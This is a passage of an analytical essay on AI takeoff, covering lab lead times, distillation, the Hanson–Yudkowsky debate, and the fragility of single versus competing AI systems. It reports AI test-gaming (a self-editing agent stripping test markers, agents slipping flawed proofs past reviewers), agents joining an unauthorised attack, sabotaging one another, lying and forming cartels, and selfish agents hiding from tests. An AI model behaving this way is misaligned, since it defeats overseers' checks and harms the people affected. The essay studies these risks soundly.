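| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 4.4 |

The times are for the first developer to reach each milestone. In the closed scenario, the leading laboratory starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1, the other two start below 1, and few improvements transfer between them. Small differences in their internal loops gradually widen the gap. In the open scenario, all three are below 1 on their own, but strong transfers spread each improvement to the others. The global competition scenario has more funding and reaches AGI first, but its transfers are weaker and uneven, with a network number of about 1.15, and it takes longer to go from AGI to superintelligence.

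The open ecosystem does best after AGI because Burtsev gave it strong transfers. He chose those numbers to illustrate a mechanism, rather than estimating them from data, and he did not hold total feedback equal across the scenarios. He also assumes that research effort is only a fifth lower under openness. The drop could be larger, because companies that expect rivals to copy them have less reason to pay for research. So we can't conclude from the scenarios that open development would be faster. They do show that a shared takeoff can be as abrupt as a local one, and that keeping the leading laboratories apart could slow it down.

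### How long anyone stays ahead

Burtsev lists transfers between organisations among the quantities researchers still have to measure, but their effects are easier to observe. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model has the highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

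The count tracks models, though, so a company's new model can end the lead of its old one. o1 replaced o1-mini, another OpenAI model, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI stayed ahead for 194 days in total. Epoch AI also treats any higher score as a change of leader. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0, although the margin of uncertainty around each score spans more than ten points. Several of the leads would be somewhat longer if only clear differences counted, but differences this small also mean that the top companies are very close.

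The leading models were still close in late November. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 led a similar index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, only at the model's most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models were tied.

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

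### How far behind the followers are

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computers can run them. Researchers measure how far these models lag behind closed ones by checking how long ago the best closed models reached the level of today's best open models.

How far open models appear to lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better, and gets a longer lag if the open model has to score higher. The choice of benchmark also matters, because developers can tune their models to well-known public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag nearly twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see, as on public ones. Some of that difference may come from hosting mistakes, because people who run private tests often use outside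 hosting companies, whose errors can make an open model look worse than it is.

Lags also vary by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers computer security, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Comparison | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
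|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Computer security, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
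| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

These lags are short by the standards of most industries, but they don't seem to be shrinking. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, late November 2026) reported that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could grow to nine months.

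Research has sped up at the same time, at least at Anthropic if METR's estimate is right, so a constant lag in months means a growing gap in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, may be an example. By Raschka's count it was only about three months behind, but Tom's Hardware reports that it scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The two comparisons may use different tests, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. Still, when the leaders are improving quickly, we should expect even a short lag to leave a wide gap.

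### How followers catch up

Gains can spread through publication. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and competitors built on it. Staff also take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, whose model ended GPT-4's long lead.

Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps a follower. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model to reason. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, with its weights and a description of the method. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was at its smallest that month. DeepSeek's paper also let American companies learn from a Chinese one, and Burtsev's network needs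 gains to flow back in this way.

The most disputed method is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. The new model picks up some of the better model's abilities, and its developers don't need the better model's weights or code. Many people in the industry believe Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation, though Tom's Hardware notes that several deny it. Developers of closed models now hide their models' reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026.

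According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. It also hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models. OpenAI and Google signed after a day, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week.

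The lag figures don't show how much followers gain from each of these routes. Better defences against distillation could lengthen the lag considerably if distillation accounts for most of the catching up, but they will make little difference if followers rely mainly on published ideas and their own research.

### What followers can't easily copy

Software can spread much faster than computers can, and some evidence suggests that followers can catch up. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released eight and a half months after GPT-5, scored about the same with roughly a seventh of the training computation. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used perhaps eight times as much as GPT-5 and still scored lower. Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they suggest that catching up takes far less computation than leading and that computing power alone isn't enough to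 take the lead.

Computing power would matter more if AI systems did most of the research, because a laboratory's computers would determine how many AI researchers it could run. A rival that copied the leader's software perfectly but had a tenth of its computing power could run only a tenth as many. Access to the best chips is already uneven. The US government has tightened its rules on Asian data centres outside China that rent computers to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases as a result.

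Developers can also use a model themselves before anyone else can, and competitors can't distill it during that time because distillation requires the model's answers. Epoch AI says its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too low, partly because leading companies don't always release their best systems. For example, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came from an unreleased system. If a company uses a model internally for two months before release, and others match it four months after release, the company has a six-month lead. With ability doubling monthly, that would make it 64 times as capable as the followers, instead of 16 times. Its closest rivals have unreleased models too, so outsiders can't tell from public scores how close the leading companies are.

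Some developers give selected partners early access. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partners in the Project Glasswing programme were already using it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Anthropic and its partners had the model first, but anyone who uses the repaired software benefits. This resembles Christiano's suggestion that early AI systems could secure vulnerable computers before a more dangerous system arrives.

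So far, such restrictions have delayed access rather than prevented it. Mythos Preview was later released publicly, and by late November OpenAI was selling access to GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month. But open-weight releases have become slower. @IT reports that Meta published Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1's, and never published those of a later model, Behemoth. Meta has since moved to closed models.

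If a fast takeoff began under these conditions, it would probably start with a few American companies nearly level with one another and everyone else some months behind. That would make it harder, though not impossible, for a single company to outpace the rest of the world combined. A seven-week lead, the recent median for a single model, would make a company only about 10 per cent more capable than its closest rival if ability doubled every year, but three times as capable if it doubled every month.

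### How the predictions of 2008 turned out

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether gains would spread, but they also made smaller predictions that later events have tested. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written when GPT-4 was new, reviews their published debate and asks, for each prediction, whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened. It treats five of the predictions as fairly easy to judge.

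| Question | Who did better | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc's hand-written knowledge a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Language models surpassed Cyc without using its knowledge |
| Would AI arrive before emulations of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | AI advanced quickly, while emulations remained distant |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Most developers settled on similar neural networks and reused trained ones |
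| Would one project's improvements help others? | Hanson, who said yes | A better transformer helps with speech, images and text alike |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it | Progress after 2012 depended on much larger amounts of computing |

The last result is probably the most damaging to Yudkowsky. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Instead, developers doubled the computing power they used to train models about every six months between 2012 and 2020. Yudkowsky's win on emulations counts for less, because both men had said they were very unsure about dates.

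Other predictions were harder to score. Yudkowsky thought that a good enough design could do without most of the knowledge people had accumulated. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, which he took as support. But DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II needed human data to get started, and GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The review rates this prediction unclear. It leans towards Hanson's view that progress would come from many small improvements rather than a few large insights. Overall, it puts Hanson slightly ahead, but says other weightings could produce a tie or a clear win for him.

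Some readers rejected the verdict on sharing. One pointed out that developers can average the weights of two related image generators, but not those of separately built language models. Distillation partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky was right that different systems can't simply exchange their internal knowledge, but developers found that they could transfer much of one system's ability by training another on its answers alone. Another reader sided with Yudkowsky on sharing because developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. This reader thought it was too early to judge most of the questions, and gave Yudkowsky clear credit only for expecting AI fairly soon and with very general designs. They credited Hanson with foreseeing the importance of computing power, large investments, and big projects that sell their output to the world.

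Five results are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since both of Hanson's wins on sharing come from the industry's convergence on neural networks, especially transformers. The predictions also cover the years before AI could do much of its own research, while Yudkowsky's main claim was about what would happen afterwards. Improvements spread in those years partly because the people who made them published papers and changed jobs. A company whose AI made most of its improvements would have fewer people who could take them to a rival.

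## Which kind of growth is more fragile?

Either kind of growth can go astray, collapse because of a single fault, or leave people unable to correct a mistake in time, and neither kind does better on all three counts. Rivals who copy an improvement also copy its faults. A company that keeps its improvements to itself doesn't spread their faults, but outsiders then can't notice those faults by comparing its system with another.

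### Errors that pass to every successor

A system that builds its own successor passes on its mistakes along with its skills. Suppose each round has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a flaw in the system's goals, and later versions keep the flaw because they judge themselves by the same goals. The chance of such a flaw is about 10 per cent after ten rounds and 63 per cent after a hundred. If an outside check caught nine flaws in ten, the chance after a hundred rounds would be just under 10 per cent. Faster rounds also leave people less time to notice a flaw, since a hundred rounds take 25 years at three months each but less than two years at a week each.

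The check has to be independent of the system it checks. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that help mathematicians, some by writing arguments and others by reviewing them. It reports that an agent that can't repair a flawed argument sometimes keeps revising it until the reviewer can no longer detect the error. Repetition alone can also get a flawed argument past the reviewer. If a reviewer catches 90 per cent of flawed arguments and an agent submits ten different flawed versions, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Adding another reviewer helps only if it misses different errors.

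Lo and Zhao cite an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits itself. One test looked for hallucinated tool use, in which an agent claims to have run a tool it never ran. A descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers the test relied on, without fixing the underlying problem. A person who read the code could see what had happened, but a system that used only the score would have built its next version on that agent.

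### Search under a wrong evaluator

Lo and Zhao prove a theorem about this kind of failure. It uses their nesting model, in which a line grows fastest when its behaviour, a single number, matches its environment. Imagine that the best value is 0.6 and the agents start at 0.4, but their evaluator rewards closeness to 0.55. Search and learning then both move them towards 0.55. The theorem has three parts:

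- By the evaluator's measure, the agents improve exactly as fast as they would with a correct target, and trying more variants speeds them up further.
- Their real losses never fall below what it costs to behave at 0.55 in a world that calls for 0.6. More search only brings them to the wrong target sooner.
- The population as a whole eventually recovers if some of its members already have the right behaviour, because those members leave more descendants.

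This recovery comes from selection on real outcomes, which doesn't depend on the evaluator. Recovery can be extremely slow, and is slowest when the evaluator is nearly right. The table applies Lo and Zhao's formulas to a population in which one member in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour.

| Evaluator's target (the best value is 0.6) | Growth the agents still lose per generation | Generations until the right behaviour reaches half the population |
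|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | About 50 |
| 0.5 | 2% | About 460 |
| 0.55 | 0.5% | About 1,800 |
| 0.59 | 0.02% | About 44,000 |

Lenski's bacteria would go through 1,800 generations in about nine months, but an AI company completing one round every three months would need 450 years for 1,800 rounds. Small errors last longest because they harm the agents so little.

The model also includes only one kind of harm, lost growth. If an AI system's mistake hurt people without slowing the system's growth, selection would never correct it. Selection can correct a mistake that does slow growth only if a competitor behaves differently, and a single system far ahead of everyone has no such competitor.

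### When there is no second try

Yudkowsky has long argued that people must get the goals of a much smarter system right on the first critical attempt, because a system with the wrong goals could stop them from making another. This is the most serious form of fragility for a single winner. Patients can try a different medicine if one competitor's doesn't work, but people may have no alternative to a system that has already outgrown everything that could restrain it.

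A single project also has the advantage that it can stop for a year without being overtaken, return to a saved version, or test a new model for as long as it likes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety imagines the best case, in which a laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple recipe for human-level AI. It sells the result cheaply enough that nobody bothers to build a competitor, and its trustworthy researchers shape nearly every advanced AI in the world. Hendrycks considers this story highly improbable.

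A single project keeps its advantages only while its staff can see what the system is doing and switch it off. Restoring a saved version works well for software that runs on the developer's own machines, but it helps much less once a system has spread copies of itself or made irreversible decisions. A single project is therefore safest early on, when its staff are most free to stop, and most dangerous if an error survives until the system is powerful.

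### What competition protects

If one of many competing developers reaches a dead end with its design, the others can continue with different designs, and its customers can move to them. Rivals and customers also test each design constantly, because both have reasons to look for faults that its developer would prefer to ignore.

Hendrycks compares variety among AI systems to a farmer planting several kinds of seed so that one disease can't destroy the whole field. He also cites Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about group decisions. If eleven judges each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right 98.8 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80 per cent of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

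### Shared models that fail together

Suppose ten companies use ten different models to look for dangerous flaws in software, and each model misses a given flaw 5 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, all ten companies miss the same flaw about once in ten trillion cases. Now suppose they all switch to one better model that misses only 1 per cent. Each company misses fewer flaws, but because they all miss the same ones, a flaw gets past all ten once in a hundred cases.

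Economists and computer scientists call this kind of dependence monoculture. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that it can leave everyone worse off even when nothing malfunctions. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with its own staff or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. Each firm may do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Yet together they can hire worse employees than if both had relied on their staff. When the firms rank applicants separately, one may recognize a good applicant whom the other underrates, but a shared ranking removes that chance.

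Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing on questions with four options would have produced a figure of one third. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they had different developers and designs. Convergence on similar neural networks helped improvements spread, and it probably helps errors spread too. Distillation can also pass a leading model's faults to its followers along with its abilities.

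In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on another company, according to METR. Some justified continuing by pointing out that other agents were already doing it. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson treats this as correlated failure, in which, when one copy of a model starts to misbehave, other copies in the same situation are likely to follow. He cautions that nobody yet knows how strongly the agents influenced one another, because those that joined may already have been inclined to cheat.

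Copies can also fail together without contact. Many agents may read the same web page or work on the same company's code, and something in it may trigger a fault they all share. Anderson points out that developers could miss this danger if their safety case rests on evidence that a model has no secret long-term plan. He sensibly recommends monitoring agents with a model from a different family, but given what Kim and colleagues found, the monitor may still miss some of the same things.

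### Cascades and late warnings

Groups of agents can fail even when no member has an obvious fault. Hammond, Chan and colleagues warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that errors which do little harm in one system can grow as they pass through a network. Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe failures that nobody can trace to a single agent in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson discusses, agents working on the same software had orders to convert it into different programming languages. The orders were harmless, but the agents often tried to shut one another down, and some turned to sabotage.

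An error spreads through a network much as growth does, with its own reproduction number. If each agent that adopts a bad method passes it to two others, the tenth round alone adds more than a thousand cases. If checks block 60 per cent of these transfers, each agent passes the method to only 0.8 others on average and the spread dies out. But the checks have to act while the error is still spreading. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell several per cent within minutes as automated traders reacted to one another's sales. A five-second halt in one futures market helped end the fall, which was possible because the exchange had built in the halt beforehand. Prices recovered most of their losses within about half an hour.

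Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a simulated mathematics conference that Google DeepMind ran with a hundred AI agents. A trick for getting credit for empty proofs spread until the contest collapsed about half an hour later. Some agents had noticed the cheating and objected, but the organisers read their complaints only afterwards. Having many independent agents improves the odds that one will spot an error, though people can still be too slow to act on the warning.

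### Races that punish caution

Competition can also weaken safety checks. Suppose two companies each complete a round of development every three months, and each round makes their system 20 per cent more capable. If one company adds a month of safety testing to every round, it completes six rounds in two years while its rival completes eight, and the rival's system ends up 1.44 times as capable. If AI then shortens development to one month but testing still takes a month, the careful company completes 12 rounds in two years and its rival 24, which makes the rival's system almost nine times as capable. Testing therefore puts the careful company further behind as development gets faster, unless testing speeds up as well.

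In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect similar pressure on every organisation that uses AI. A company that insists on close human oversight may make decisions more slowly than one that leaves them to machines, and people who resist the change lose out to those who don't. In Hendrycks's version, oversight fades because nothing has gone wrong for a while. For instance, after an AI has produced good advertisements for a year, a company might stop checking them and then give the AI a budget.

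In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation and doubt that market competition must produce dangerous products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become very safe. A crash is impossible to hide, investigators can usually find its cause, and passengers avoid an airline they don't trust. Some AI failures, such as leaked customer data, are also visible and costly to the company responsible. Market pressure protects much less against harm that appears years later or falls on people who never bought the product.

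Regulators could help by requiring the same month of testing from every company, so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind. A project without rivals wouldn't need such a rule, because it could spend a month testing without being overtaken. This is one of the few ways in which growth through a single system is clearly less fragile.

### Why selection might favour selfish AI

Competition could keep AI development going through all of these failures and still destroy what people wanted from it. A varied population of AI systems that survives any single fault would also be hard for people to switch off.

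Hendrycks argues that selection would make this ecosystem hostile to people. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI agents differ from one another, new ones resemble older ones, and companies copy some more than others. These are Lewontin's three conditions, so natural selection applies.
2. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which increases an agent's own spread at the expense of others. The agent need not intend any harm, just as a cuckoo has no malice towards the birds that raise its chicks.
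3. Competition between companies and between armies will weaken people's efforts to select for anything else.
4. The most influential AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish, even if many developers build altruistic ones.

He illustrates the mechanism with rules of conduct. One company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. It may rarely do so, but over many decisions it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it.

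Even a small advantage can quickly make less scrupulous agents the majority if generations are short. If they start as one agent in a thousand and spread 1 per cent faster per generation, they become the majority after about 700 generations. That is more than 17,000 years for people but less than two years for software that produces a new generation every day. The calculation assumes that breaking the rules remains an advantage. Large fines and lost customers could reverse that, and Hendrycks recommends regulation, limits on what agents may do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

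### Domesticated machines

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Those conditions are minimal enough to cover dog breeding as well as life in the wild. Breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. So far, AI systems resemble the dogs, because people decide which models to develop, release and retire. GPT-4, for example, didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

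They add that engineers, unlike natural selection, can predict some effects of a change and make large changes at once. Developers also draw on ideas from many systems, whereas an organism inherits its genes from one or two parents. They argue that Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include all this, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill efficiently. The result depends on what breeders want and whether they keep control of reproduction. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, they would "go feral", like escaped animals. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection among such systems could be a grave danger.

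Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training in business and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. The case partly supports both sides, because training for a competitive setting produced the kind of traits that Hendrycks fears, but people noticed and removed them.

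The domestication reply is weaker when breeders can't see what they are selecting. Darwin similarly noted that farmers could act only on visible traits, while nature acted on every internal organ. AI developers select largely on test results, so a clever agent with selfish goals might behave well during tests to survive them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also know of no good reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing.

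Hidden faults can arise without a selfish motive. The agent that removed the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine only changed some code and received a high score. If developers remove every fault they can detect, the remaining faults will be ones they can't. Domestication is therefore limited by how well breeders can evaluate agents, and a single self-improving system has the same weakness. But many breeders using different tests are less likely to all miss the same fault.

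### An economy that no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner wanted. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they tend to keep people alive, healthy and reasonably content. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for more than a century.

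If AI replaces most human work, governments will depend less on their citizens. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' wages has a strong interest in their education and goodwill, while one that lives on taxes from AI profits has much less. Companies that grow rich from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for citizens to defend their own position. Even cruel governments have needed workers and soldiers, and they tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs, but AI could remove that limit.

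People might not notice the loss for a long time. If human income grew by 2 per cent a year while the whole economy grew by 20 per cent, people would be almost 50 per cent richer after 20 years, but their share of total income would have fallen from 100 per cent to about 4 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

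*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, which it notes all assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because people who lost their jobs would still have votes, and many would own shares, so they could demand part of the profits or block new data centres before they lost their influence. Workers' share of income also stayed remarkably stable through earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may take over nearly all of them. They also expect political and economic influence to weaken together, so people couldn't use one to restore the other. Their case is a chain of plausible mechanisms rather than a measured trend, but they are right that aligning each AI with its owner wouldn't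 prevent people from losing influence.

A single dominant company could also make human work unnecessary, and its owners would then hold most of the power. With many competing companies, no one would hold that power or be able to stop the process alone. Growth through competition is therefore more robust as a process, but this robustness could also make its slow failures hard to reverse.

### Would selection end among exact copies?

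The danger Hendrycks describes would end if advanced AI systems stopped selection by copying themselves exactly. Readers who discussed Kumar's question about wanting and selection disagreed about whether this would happen. One who expected exact copying argued that a system able to design better improvements itself would gain nothing from random changes.

Near-perfect copying is possible. According to Boudry and Friederich, cells make at most about one error for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy, and a human cell copies about six billion letters each time it divides. Software can do far better by comparing the checksums of the original and the copy, which are short codes calculated from each file. With a good checksum of only 32 bytes, a random error would go undetected about once in 10^77 cases.

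But selection could continue among rival systems that already differ. Suppose ten AI systems from different makers are equally common and all copy themselves perfectly. If one grows 1 per cent faster per month than the others, it will make up 99 per cent of the total after about 57 years. If it grows 10 per cent faster, this will take about six years. Selection would end only when the systems no longer differed in ways that affected growth, or when they agreed to stop competing.

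The reader who expected selection to end allowed for a contest of this kind. He thought the only superintelligences would be those people had built before one of them became strong enough to prevent any more, and that these would then either cooperate almost perfectly or compete almost totally. Competition among a few systems would be more limited than open-ended evolution, but it can still favour the system that cares least about people.

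Exact copying also doesn't keep goals stable through upgrades, as another reader objected. A checksum can show that a copy is identical, but an improved successor is deliberately different, so someone has to judge whether it still has the same goals. The first reader replied that only a few upgrades, perhaps none, would put a system's goals at risk before it began to spread. That would be reassuring if improvement came in a few large steps, but in a loop with hundreds of rounds, the goals could shift in any of them.

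Perfect copying would also preserve bad goals as faithfully as good ones. In Lo and Zhao's theorem, a population recovers from a wrong evaluator only because selection continues and some of its members behave differently. If the winning systems ended both selection and variety, their goals would stop drifting, but only their own judgement could correct an existing mistake.
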